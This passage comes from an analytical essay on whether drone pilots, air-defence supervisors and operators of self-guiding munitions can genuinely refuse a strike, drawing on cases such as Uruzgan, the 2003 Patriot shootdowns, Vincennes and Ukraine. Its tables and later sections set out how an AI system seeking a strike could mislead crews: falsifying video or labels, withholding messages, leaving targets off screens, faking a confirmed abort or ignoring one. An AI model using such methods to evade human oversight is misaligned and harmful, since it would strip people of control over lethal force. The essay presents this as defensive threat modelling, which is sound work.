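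Said's most useful proposal, which he described to Stars and Stripes (2021), was a cross-check in which someone asks what else the video could show. This person would need to start early in the day, because a sceptic who joined at 4:51 would have had two minutes to challenge a view that others had agreed on for eight hours.

### The pilots who said no to Talon Anvil

The crews in both Afghan cases believed in the strike, but pilots over Syria sometimes did not. In December 2021 the New York Times described Talon Anvil, a secret US unit that chose targets in the war against the Islamic State between 2014 and 2019. The senior enlisted commando on duty could order a strike by the unit's own armed drones or by crewed aircraft, according to The Week's *NYT*. Pilots at times refused to drop bombs because the unit wanted to hit questionable targets in densely populated areas, according to the Times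 report, as quoted in Common Dreams' *‘Stomach-Wrenching’ Report Reveals Secret US Strike Command’s High Civilian Death Toll* (2021).

These pilots evidently had enough information to doubt the target, time to say so and control to withhold their bombs. But the passage doesn't make clear whether they were flying drones or were aboard the aircraft, how often they refused, or whether someone else then bombed the same targets. The unit had its own drones and could ask other crews, so it could easily have replaced a pilot who refused. Talon Anvil's partners in the military and the CIA also complained through official channels, but their superiors ignored them, according to Democracy Now!'s *NYT* (2021).

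If the refusing pilots were in their aircraft, they had an advantage over a drone crew, because a bomber pilot who refuses flies home with the bombs. A drone crew that refuses can be replaced while the aircraft stays over the target with its missiles, since crews already hand over control in mid-flight when their shifts end.

Members of the unit also reportedly pointed drone cameras away from targets shortly before impact so that there would be no video evidence. A pilot who refused such a strike would then have no way to prove that the refusal was right.

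Talon Anvil is still the best evidence here that crews do refuse. The Uruzgan and Kabul inquiries followed strikes that went wrong, so they reveal little about how often crews hold fire.

### Software joins the crew

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. As of 2026, software can mark objects for the crew, search old recordings and keep a camera pointed at a moving car. Some of this processing can take place on the aircraft. In 2020 the Reaper's manufacturer flew one with a pod whose computer could detect and classify objects during the flight. Crews are also taking on new kinds of target. Defense One (2026) reports that a Reaper has shot down aerial targets in a test with a fairly cheap laser-guided missile. The same crew will need a very different attitude to hesitation when it shoots at drones than when it follows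 a car.

Better software might have prevented the Uruzgan strike. The convoy was about 5.5 kilometres from the US team when the crew first saw it, and 15 kilometres away when the helicopters attacked. A colonel at Bagram who pressed for a strike believed the convoy was still approaching. He had not looked at a map and had missed the direction indicator in the corner of the video. A program without artificial intelligence could have displayed "15 km, moving away" in large letters.

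Image recognition could help or harm, depending on what its designers train it to find. The Predator crew welcomed reports of rifles and resented reports of children. A program that marked weapons but not children would have given them more of the evidence they wanted. Automatic tracking also has a drawback, because if it keeps the laser on a car, the sensor operator has to override it quickly to steer a missile away.

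### Honest mistakes and hostile software

| Condition | If the machine is honestly mistaken | If an AI system wants the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Live video, often for hours, but from high up and with other people's interpretations attached | The system could alter the video, the labels or the messages |
| Time | Usually enough before release, rarely enough after it | The system could invent an emergency |
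| Authority | The pilot can decline to fire, at some risk to a career | The same, unless the software can fire by itself |
| Independence | Analysts and troops can contradict the crew if the person who decides can hear them | Only people and links outside the system still help |
| Variety | Several people watch, mostly the same video | The system could steer the task to a willing crew |

The crew of a large drone can often genuinely refuse a strike if the machine is wrong by accident rather than by design. Refusal is most likely when the target can wait and someone has told the crew the reasons against the attack. Hesitation still protects the people below, but a crew that has convinced itself the strike is right will not hesitate. Pilots of small drones have the same control over the attack but much less time and help, so they are likely to miss any mistake that isn't obvious from the video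 in their goggles.

An AI seeking control could mislead the pilot by withholding information, without having to fake a convincing video. In Uruzgan, withholding the analysts' messages about children and distance might have been enough. The human crew there left out one message and softened another, and no one corrected them in time. The long approval chain might not help, because the pilot, the controller, the lawyer and the general may all rely on one video feed.

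Encryption solves only part of the problem. In 2009 US officials acknowledged that militants in Iraq had recorded Predator video with cheap commercial software, because the link was unencrypted. A well-encrypted link keeps such outsiders from watching or altering the picture. It does not prevent software from altering the picture on the aircraft before encryption or in the control station after decryption.

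The trigger is vulnerable too, because pulling it only sends an electronic command to the aircraft. If an AI system could send that command itself, the pilot could no longer prevent a strike by doing nothing. A separate circuit on the aircraft would restore that protection by releasing a missile only after a signed command from the pilot, but it would not help a pilot whose understanding of the situation is wrong.

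The pilot of a large drone therefore cannot genuinely refuse a strike that the software recommends unless someone else can see the target without the drone's link. In Uruzgan the US team could not see the convoy, and in Kabul the strike cell had no intelligence from the ground. The crews who stopped were in helicopters, close enough to notice the colour of people's clothes. Sending people that close puts them in danger, which armed forces buy drones to avoid. A second drone with its own link and crew would be safer.

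The pilot of a small drone may be better protected against an AI system that falsifies the picture. Many cheap drones send analogue video straight from the camera to the goggles, with no software in between that could recognise a person or remove one. But the pilot usually gets the target's location from someone else, often on a shared digital map. If the map wrongly marks a farmhouse as an enemy position, the pilot will see a real farmhouse and may still fly the drone into it.

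## Can the supervisor of a weapon that selects its own targets refuse?

A drone pilot can prevent a strike by doing nothing, but an air defence crew that has switched its system to automatic must intervene, because the system otherwise fires at whatever its software classifies as hostile. Armed forces have used such systems for decades, and there are detailed records of how supervisors behaved under pressure in a few disastrous shootdowns.

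### Two modes and three orders

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks each object, and its software classifies it by how it flies and how it responds to an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) challenge. The crew works in a shelter on a truck and sees the objects as symbols on a screen.

Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with Patriot and similar systems, describes Patriot's two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot can't fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. The operator can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley mainly objects that automatic mode is close to all or nothing, with few chances for a person to influence what the software does next.

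Aegis, the system on many US Navy warships, is more adjustable. Crews write rules in advance for how the computer automatically handles targets that meet certain conditions. The U.S. Department of Defense describes an ordinary sequence in which operators select a weapon and the system calculates when to fire, all within seconds. A Navy training slide, *Weapon Posture 1*, leaves automatic engagement to the command's discretion. With either system, whoever chooses the mode or writes the rules may have more influence over a shot than the person at the console when the target appears.

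The orders for stopping a shot are easy to confuse. The US Army's air defence manual, *FM 3-01* (2020), defines three:

| Order | Effect on new shots | Effect on missiles already in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Stops firing in an emergency | The unit must keep them from hitting, if technically possible |
| Cease fire | Stops the firing sequence against one target | They may still hit |
| Engage hold | Stops the system from engaging one target automatically | They may still hit |

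A supervisor who realises that a missile is chasing an airliner must order "hold fire" to stop it. "Cease fire" sounds just as final but would let the missile hit the airliner, because that order is usually meant to keep two units from shooting at the same target.

### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower and far more crowded airspace. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each engagement, so crews switched to automatic. Hawley writes that the war left the Army complacent. Despite Hawley's 1992 paper warning about the risks, the Army went on to reduce its crews' training and experience.

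Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The crew fired and killed both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes, including these:

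- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just the ones Iraq might have, and were so broad that a descending jet met them.
- The Tornado's IFF did not answer, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

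The crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command concluded that they had followed the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Sharkey cites the Patriot shootdowns as an example of errors caused by having to veto quickly. Time pressure explains only part of the Tornado case, because the crew's training discouraged them from using the short time they had. The British inquiry also describes the crew as launching the missile, so the weapon did not simply fire because nobody objected.

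The second shootdown came closer to that. After the loss of the Tornado, batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, apparently so that commanders could take a second look before any shot. On 2 April, radar interference created a false ballistic missile on the screens. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor searched for the ballistic missile with its seeker, found a US Navy F-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

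The standby rule was a good idea because nothing could fire under it until someone acted. But the crews could not make a launcher ready without also permitting it to fire.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during the 30-day campaign, while the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. The Patriots also wrongly shot down two friendly aircraft, which is only about one per 20,000 sorties but 18% of the 11 targets they engaged.

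The same imbalance makes a missing IFF answer weak evidence of an enemy. If IFF failed on 1% of friendly flights, there would be 410 silent friendly flights and nine missiles, so a silent object would be friendly about 98% of the time. The Tornado's flight path should have helped the software tell it from a missile, but the criteria were too loose.

The board recommended giving operators more control, with changes to software, displays and training. Hawley is less hopeful, because people are bad at watching a system that rarely requires them to act. An Army general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army has since taught crews to question the system's classifications. But as of 2017 it had barely lengthened their training, soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient, and similar errors still occurred in tests,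 especially when events did not follow the script. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. In the usual account, such as the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the ship's data correctly showed a slow aircraft climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the crew mistakenly believed a fighter was descending to attack them.

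The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655. In *The Fog of War* (2018), a Navy history, Cox explains that the ship picked up a military IFF signal, most likely from an F-14 fighter on the ground at Bandar Abbas. An operator mistakenly linked it to the airliner, which had just taken off from the same airport. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the official inquiry, Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Crowe wrote that the captain, Will Rogers, had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire. The first report that the aircraft was descending came only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided. Three other sailors also believed it was descending, but the inquiry could not establish whether they had concluded this independently.

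According to Cox, the Aegis computer had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to a US Navy jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about the old number, he was told "descending", which was true of the Navy jet. If Cox is right, the radar data were accurate, but the way the system numbered aircraft helped to mislead the crew. Crowe also pointed out that Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft. Kahn and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they say the crew rejected a correct identification by the system.

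The crew believed the aircraft was descending. This belief was independent of the radar data only in that it contradicted them, since the crew had no separate evidence for it. Petrov was right to disagree with a machine in 1983, but such disagreement can also cause errors.

The nearby frigate USS Sides tracked the same aircraft on its own radar, saw it climb steadily, and detected no electronic emissions typical of an F-14. Another frigate's radar also showed the aircraft flying level or climbing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending*. The captain of the Sides, David Carlson, concluded that it was an airliner but did not say so, because he assumed that the Vincennes had a better picture. He deferred to the Vincennes's system, whose data supported his conclusion, but the ship's crew had misread those data.

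Rogers also had the protection that a supervisor of an automatic system lacks. If he had done nothing, the ship would not have fired and the airliner would have flown on to Dubai. But that protection is weak when waiting seems dangerous, as it did to the Predator crew in Uruzgan. Crowe doubted that a correct altitude report would have changed the decision, since the aircraft was approaching from a military airfield and had not answered repeated warnings. Cox notes that none of the warnings went out on the air traffic control frequencies that the airliner's pilot was using.

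### The case for automatic fire

The best argument for supervised autonomy is that it saves people whom a slower defence would not protect. In 2003 the Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and the missiles killed nobody. In 1991 a single Scud that a Patriot battery failed to stop killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia.

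Even Hawley thinks a high level of automation is necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive at once. Operators who trust the system too little could be overwhelmed by decisions they should leave to it. After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often no time to ask. No more missiles came, so nobody found out how many people might have died because of the rule.

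The defence could have stopped the nine missiles without the loss of the two aircraft. Narrower criteria and the IFF codes that were missing could have saved the Tornado, and a "ready" setting that did not also mean "fire" would probably have saved the F-18. None of these changes would have slowed the defence against a real ballistic missile.

It's also hard to say how many errors supervisors prevent. Armed forces investigate when their crews shoot down friendly aircraft, but they don't publish a count of the aircraft that supervisors saved, so the published cases probably make supervision look worse than it is.

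### Swarms and uncrewed combat aircraft

Offensive weapons are moving towards a similar arrangement. In 2025 the US Air Force began flying two prototype uncrewed jets that it wants to operate alongside its fighters. That December, an uncrewed Boeing MQ-28 destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile in an Australian test. Ukrainian units have reportedly used software from Swarmer, a company, to coordinate small groups of drones, typically three. People choose the target, and the drones determine among themselves which one attacks and when.

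These are not all examples of supervised autonomy, because a person may still have to approve each use of a weapon. But the more aircraft each person controls, the stronger the temptation to let them attack unless that person objects.

Britain's 2025 defence review promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027, which would connect sensors to whichever weapon is best placed to strike. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) raises concerns about human control and civilian casualties in Britain's plans, and criticises the defence ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without those records, supervisors can't learn which kinds of target the software gets wrong.

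In missile defence, a veto benefits from a narrow class of targets, a known area and a specialised crew. All three are harder to find in an attack:

- Targets. *FM 3-01* notes that ballistic missiles have a distinct flight profile, and no civilian travels in one. A lorry carrying ammunition may look exactly like a lorry carrying flour.
- Area. A battery defends a fixed place, and planners can route friendly aircraft around it, although in 2003 they did not do this well enough. A swarm over a town has to deal with residents who don't know it is there.
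- Crew. Patriot crews specialise in one system and still lacked the expertise to supervise it properly. The supervisor of a swarm would have to judge a much wider range of targets.

Lindsay (2023) makes this argument more generally in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. AI does well in business partly because companies have plentiful data, many chances to train their systems, and laws that everyone is supposed to follow. War offers much less of all three. Patriot's history supports Lindsay, since its automatic mode suited the edge of space and then caused trouble a few miles above the ground. But some attacks take place in simpler surroundings, and a veto over strikes on warships in an empty stretch of ocean might work about as well as one in air defence.

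Attackers also have less reason than defenders to treat a supervisor's silence as consent. A delay in shooting at an incoming missile may kill the people it is aimed at, while an attacking drone can often circle or go home. Suppose eight drones each find a target at the same moment, the supervisor has 30 seconds to object, and checking one target takes 20 seconds. The supervisor can check only one, and the other seven strikes go ahead unexamined. If each strike needed approval, the supervisor could check all eight in two minutes and 40 seconds. Some targets would escape in that time, and the enemy might shoot down a drone or two. For most targets, examining seven more strikes seems worth those losses.

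### What a supervisor can still stop

| Condition | If the machine is honestly mistaken | If an AI system wants the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Mostly symbols, with little of the evidence behind them | The system could leave the target off the screen |
| Time | Seconds or a minute for one shot, but hours or days to choose the mode | The system could strike during a rush of genuine targets |
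| Authority | The crew can usually hold fire | The screen could confirm a stop that never happened |
| Independence | Other radars and headquarters can help, if they are connected and speak up | Only sensors and switches outside the system still help |
| Variety | A small crew with the same screens and drills | The system could mislead every supervisor at once |

Supervisors of air defences can refuse some shots when the software has simply made a mistake. They have the best chance with an aircraft, because it may stay in view for minutes and other radars can check it. They can rarely refuse a single shot at what looks like a ballistic missile, because there is too little time to find out that the software is wrong. They can, however, refuse in advance by keeping the automatic mode off or limiting it to certain kinds of target. The supervisor of a large swarm over a populated area is in a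 worse position than an air-defence supervisor facing either target, and usually could not genuinely refuse a particular strike.

An AI trying to take control of a weapon would have to persuade a drone pilot to fire, but it would only need a supervisor to do nothing. The simplest method would be to keep the supervisor from noticing the engagement. The AI could also label the target as something the rules allow the weapon to fire at. In 2003 the label "anti-radiation missile" allowed a Patriot battery to fire at an RAF Tornado in self-defence, so software that controls the labels can also determine which rules apply.

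The abort may also pass through the same software as the order to fire. An Army manual chapter, *Patriot Air Defense System*, explains that a launcher receives its firing command from the battery's weapons control computer, which also communicates with the missile in flight. Patriot's software has no aims of its own, but if an armed force put a capable AI system in control of that computer, the AI could fire the missile and ignore the abort.

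A launcher that a person has to make ready by hand would restore the operator's ability to refuse, as long as the system could not make it ready electronically, but it would slow the response in an emergency. The separate circuit that would protect a drone pilot's ability to refuse, by requiring a signed command for each shot, could do the same for the supervisor of an attack drone. Both measures turn the weapon into one that cannot strike without a person's approval, so that person is no longer just a supervisor. A veto alone is therefore not enough for genuine refusal when an AI system is trying to carry out the strike.

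### Who carries the blame

Critics argue that if supervisors can rarely refuse, their main job is to take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs responsibility for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. After the Iran Air shootdown, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that leaked findings blamed the sailors rather than Aegis. After the F-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and thinks the launch crew probably did not know they had fired at an aircraft.

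The Army's rules can assign responsibility in the same way. Under *FM 3-01*, when a unit loses all contact with its headquarters, its commander "bears the full weight and responsibility" for what it does or fails to do. The commander therefore has the most responsibility when the information is likely to be worst. *Meaning-less Human Control* groups the Patriot and Iran Air cases, along with the shootdowns of airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and near Tehran in 2020, under "challenges inherent to human-machine interaction".

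Supervisors do attract blame, as critics say, but those in these cases were rarely punished. The inquiry into the Vincennes recommended no discipline, and Rogers later received a medal. Crowe held that the crew had acted reasonably and that Aegis had performed as designed, and he put most of the responsibility on Iran. In the Tornado case, Central Command found no negligence. A human supervisor can therefore also make it easier to hold nobody accountable, because the designers can blame the supervisor, who can blame the information on the screen.

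A supervisor who can sometimes stop a wrongful shot is still worth having, but armed forces have an incentive to keep even one who can't. Hawley says US air defences have long had to remain under "positive human control", a requirement that nobody has clearly defined. In practice, developers and users may consider it met by "a warm body at the system's control station".

It would be fairer to hold supervisors responsible only for shots they had the information, time and means to stop. Responsibility for the rest should fall on the people who chose the automatic mode, set the criteria and decided how much to train the crew. In 2003 many of those people were far from the battery, and some had made their decisions years earlier.

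## Can anyone refuse once a weapon guides itself to its target?

A Patriot crew normally stays in contact with its missile, but many small drones in Ukraine lose contact with their pilot shortly before they hit, and onboard software flies them the rest of the way.

### Why the radio link fails near the target

A jammer drowns out the pilot's commands with noise on the same frequencies, and armed forces place jammers beside whatever they want to protect. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. Suppose a drone is 10 kilometres from its pilot and 500 metres from a jammer of equal power. It then receives the noise

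(10,000 / 500)² = 400

times as strongly as the commands. At 100 metres, the noise is 10,000 times as strong. Better antennas and changes of frequency help the pilot, but the pilot's disadvantage still grows as the drone gets closer.

The jammer is close to the drone's receiver but far from the pilot's. The pilot may therefore still receive video after losing the ability to send commands, and watch a strike that nobody can stop any more.

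Terminal guidance, in which software steers the weapon over the last stretch, resists jamming because it needs no commands. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* gives this resistance as the first reason for autonomy. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, mentions another reason, which is that drone pilots have become prime targets and a fully autonomous drone needs no pilot.

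The best-known figures on the effect of autonomous navigation come from Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government whose report *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* was published by the Washington think tank CSIS in March 2025. According to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, Bondar found that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%, with software flying the final 100 to 1,000 metres. Bondar also calls this a three- or four-fold improvement, which fits only if the old rate was near 20%. Breaking Defense (2025) reports Bondar's estimate that Ukraine wanted AI guidance in at least half the drones it bought in 2025, up from 0.5%. These are one analyst's wartime estimates, and they are now 21 months old.

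A drone's hit rate measures how often it reaches the chosen object, whether or not the choice was right. Suppose a pilot mistakes a farmer's lorry for a military one. At a hit rate of 15%, it takes almost seven drones on average to destroy the lorry, and each flight gives someone another chance to notice the mistake. At 75%, it takes 1.3. By raising the hit rate, terminal guidance makes a mistaken choice less likely to be caught in time, although it also spares people whom stray drones would have hit.

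### From lock-on to impact

An attack with terminal guidance goes through four stages:

1. Selection. The pilot sees an object in the video and decides to attack it.
2. Lock-on. The pilot marks the object on the screen, and a small computer on the drone begins to follow it. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* explains that the added module may consist of little more than a camera and a chip. In a typical design, the software searches each new image for the patch that best matches the marked object and steers towards it.
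3. Loss of link. The pilot's commands stop arriving, and the drone flies on.
4. Impact.

The operator can stop the strike until the link fails or the drone is too close to turn away, whichever comes first, but from lock-on onward, hesitating no longer protects the people at the target.

Suppose a drone flies at 28 metres per second, about 100 kilometres per hour, and locks on at 500 metres. It will hit in

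500 / 28 ≈ 18 seconds

If it cannot turn away in the last two seconds, the time left for an abort depends on where the link fails:

| Link fails | Time in which the pilot can abort |
|---|---|
| Never | 16 s |
| 300 metres from the target | 7 s |
| 450 metres from the target | 2 s |
| At lock-on | None |

In the earlier time budget, an operator with a weapon in flight needed 42 seconds to refuse, or 22 without checking anything. Even a perfect link would therefore leave too little time for a pilot who starts to have doubts only after lock-on. A pilot who was already uneasy and then sees a child only has to press a button, and might be able to do that in seven seconds.

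Locking on later would give the pilot a better view. Suppose the camera's picture is 640 pixels wide and covers an angle of 60 degrees. At 500 metres, each pixel covers about 0.9 metres, so an adult is two pixels tall. The pilot may recognise a lorry at that distance but cannot see who is standing beside it. At 100 metres, an adult is about ten pixels tall and the pilot could see them. But jamming may cut the link long before then, which pushes pilots to lock on while they can see less. A zoom lens would help, but it would add expense and weight.

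The software can also lose the object. If the lorry drives through smoke or behind trees, the drone may start following a similar lorry on the other side, and without a link the pilot cannot correct it.

### When an abort works

Loitering munitions circle over an area until someone finds a target, then dive into the target. Some have a built-in abort. AeroVironment, the American maker of Switchblade, advertises a "wave-off" that lets the operator call off an attack and send the munition after something else. Israel Aerospace Industries advertises a similar function for its Harop. These manufacturers' descriptions are little evidence of how the abort performs under heavy jamming.

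The wave-off is a radio command. It works if the link is up, the operator is still watching, and the munition has enough height and speed left to pull out of the dive. In open country without jammers, the operator can have a real chance to refuse. Near a well-defended target, the command may fail over the final few hundred metres, which is where armed forces want terminal guidance.

Designers have to decide what the weapon does if the link fails during the dive. If it breaks off, losing the link spares the people below, but an enemy can protect any tank with a cheap jammer. If it carries on, jamming doesn't protect the tank, but an operator who sees a child can't call off the attack. When the link is jammed, the weapon receives no abort whether or not the operator has sent one. A commander could still choose the setting to suit the target, for example carrying on against a tank in open country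 at the front and breaking off near houses.

Some drone pilots in Ukraine steer through a thin optical fibre that unwinds behind the drone. Radio jammers can't affect the fibre, so the pilot can turn the drone away until the last second or two. The spool adds weight and limits the range, and the fibre can snag or break. But within the fibre's range, an armed force can't honestly claim that jamming forces it to let software finish the attack.

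### The lost-link rule

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 deals with part of this problem. Its 2012 version required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that, if communications were degraded or lost, the weapons would not select and engage targets that "have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator". The 2023 version has much the same effect because it defines a semi-autonomous weapon, in a passage Sari quotes, as one intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

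The rule ties the strike to a person's choice. If a pilot locks on to a lorry and the link fails, the drone must not attack a bus instead. The rule is worth having because a drone that could pick a new target after losing contact would become fully autonomous whenever the enemy jammed its link.

But the rule lets the drone continue towards the lorry, even if children have since gathered around it. The pilot also may not have picked the vehicle that the weapon hits, because a "specific target group" may be a whole column of vehicles. The rule covers only semi-autonomous weapons. War on the Rocks points out that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, so officials can approve one that keeps choosing targets without a link.

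The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) has a more general rule that helps a little. A weapon that can't keep to its intended limits must stop or obtain further input. After the link fails, it can't obtain any input, so it would have to break off. However, this applies only if someone set a limit that the weapon can detect it is breaking. It can detect that it is leaving an assigned square kilometre, for example, but not that it is about to hit someone the operator would have spared.

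These requirements may change soon. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and then reviewed annually. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the "compressed" timetable and asked how the Pentagon would limit unintended harm to Americans and allies.

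### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

Some drones reportedly go further than terminal guidance and choose the individual target themselves. On 10 June, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) disclosed a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut two years earlier, citing the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy. Ten quadcopters flew to the front in "Terminator Mode", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Kokhanovskyy says in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* that there was no connection and no video, and that "everything it sees will be killed". At least two soldiers died, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026).

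The claim comes from a single source, a man who sells drones. Ukraine has not confirmed it, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), which adds that weapons without a data link may leave few operator logs or recordings. If the drones sent back no video, the claim that they killed soldiers must depend on other evidence, such as observation by a second drone or a later search of the area. The article also reports that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. This is hard to reconcile with Ukraine's reported plan to put such guidance in half its new drones, so official policy may not reflect what units do.

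If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, nobody could refuse any of the individual strikes. Such a drone would have killed the Russian soldier who surrendered to a Ukrainian drone crew near Bakhmut in 2023.

### A filling station in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is better for a Russian strike on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians near a filling station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer, reporting for the New York Times, writes that people programmed the drone to fly to the filling station. There it selected its exact target itself, most likely propane tanks, but hit a wall. One of the dead was Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who had tried to run away.

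Ukrainian investigators found that the drones had no antennas and carried Nvidia minicomputers. The computers' contents were unencrypted, so the investigators could see terrain images for navigation and code that listed the types of object to attack. Meduza, a Russian news outlet in exile, adds that about six drones flew together and none of them transmitted radio signals. But it notes that the Times published no pictures of the wreckage from the drone that killed the three people. The reporters photographed the computers from two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed only what kind of computer they were. This is strong evidence that Russia is testing such drones, but weaker evidence of what the drone that killed the three people was aiming at when it crashed.

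"Guided entirely by AI" in the headline goes too far, because a person chose the filling station. That person had an obvious reason to refuse, since a filling station in a city is normally a civilian object. A pilot with a perfect video link might have carried out the same attack willingly, like the Russian operators who attacked civilians near Kherson. But autonomy removed the last chance for someone to see Bubynets running and turn the drone away. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) attributes the crash to the drone's failure to steer around a building, and a pilot might also have steered better.

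### Russian software with a "person" class

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described a small team in Russia, probably freelancers, who had used Claude to write software for a swarm of explosive drones. The software on each drone could choose targets, including targets in a class called "person", and order the detonation without human approval. The team had trained an image classifier on footage of the war, with targets sorted into "enemy" and "friendly". Anthropic mentions no class for civilians. If there was none, the software would have had to classify a farmer in a field as enemy or friendly, or ignore them.

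Anthropic could see what the team asked Claude to do, so its account is good evidence of what the team was trying to build. It shows that the team tested the software in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards. It doesn't show that a drone flew with the software, and Anthropic doesn't connect the team with the strike in Zaporizhzhia. The team claimed to have funding from the Russian defence ministry, among others, but Anthropic couldn't verify this. Anthropic banned the accounts, which ended Claude's help, but the team kept the code it had already saved.

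### Refusing at launch

Some defenders of these weapons argue that people can still refuse, but must do so earlier. On this view, presented in War on the Rocks, human judgement belongs in the decision to authorise force before deployment, and the phrase "in the loop" wrongly suggests continuous oversight that even conventional weapons lack. A gunner can refuse to fire an artillery shell, but nobody can recall it afterwards. Kramer also reports an argument that weapons should be required to carry AI, because a shell cannot detect what it will hit, while a weapon with a camera might detect a reason not to strike.

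Both arguments have some force. Refusal at launch works well when the strike is already wrong and the launcher can find that out, as in Zaporizhzhia. It does much less about anything that changes on the way. Here is how far people can move before a drone flying at 28 metres per second arrives:

| Last human decision | Time to impact | Distance on foot | Distance by car at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
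| Lock-on at 100 metres | 4 s | 5 m | 50 m |
| Lock-on at 500 metres | 18 s | 25 m | 250 m |
| Launch from 20 kilometres | 12 min | 1 km | 10 km |

A pilot who locks on at 500 metres with a clear view can make sure no one on foot is close enough to walk into the explosion. An operator who launches from 20 kilometres away would have to account for everyone within a kilometre of the target. That may be possible around an isolated ammunition depot in a forest, but it's practically impossible in a town, where the operator can only estimate how many people are usually there.

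A commander also can't refuse individual strikes when the weapon searches for a category of target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the people behind the strike in Zaporizhzhia "selected a target category, not a victim". Suppose an area contains 40 military lorries and ten civilian ones, and the software recognises lorries but can't tell the two kinds apart. A commander who sends ten drones, each to a different lorry, should expect to hit two civilian ones. The commander can refuse the whole mission if that is unacceptable, but can't refuse only the two wrongful strikes, because at launch nobody knows which lorries the drones will find.

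The law has the same difficulty. According to Sari, the Red Cross suggests that the operator must finish verifying the target before launch, even when the weapon has only a category to look for. Sari considers this impossible. If Sari is right, the operator also cannot fully weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military value of a target that the weapon has not found yet. Many of these launches would be unlawful under the Red Cross's view, whereas under Sari's, part of the verification takes place after launch, when there may be no one watching.

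Launching can be automated as well. Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs people "only at the last step", according to Small Wars Journal (2026), which adds, "For now." Interceptors that attack other drones raise fewer worries because their targets carry nobody. But suppose an armed force built an attack battery of the same size that launched whenever a sensor detected a vehicle. The last person able to refuse would be whoever switched it on, perhaps days earlier. If 2% of its strikes were wrong, independently of one another, the chance of at least one wrongful strike among the 64 would be

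1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 73%

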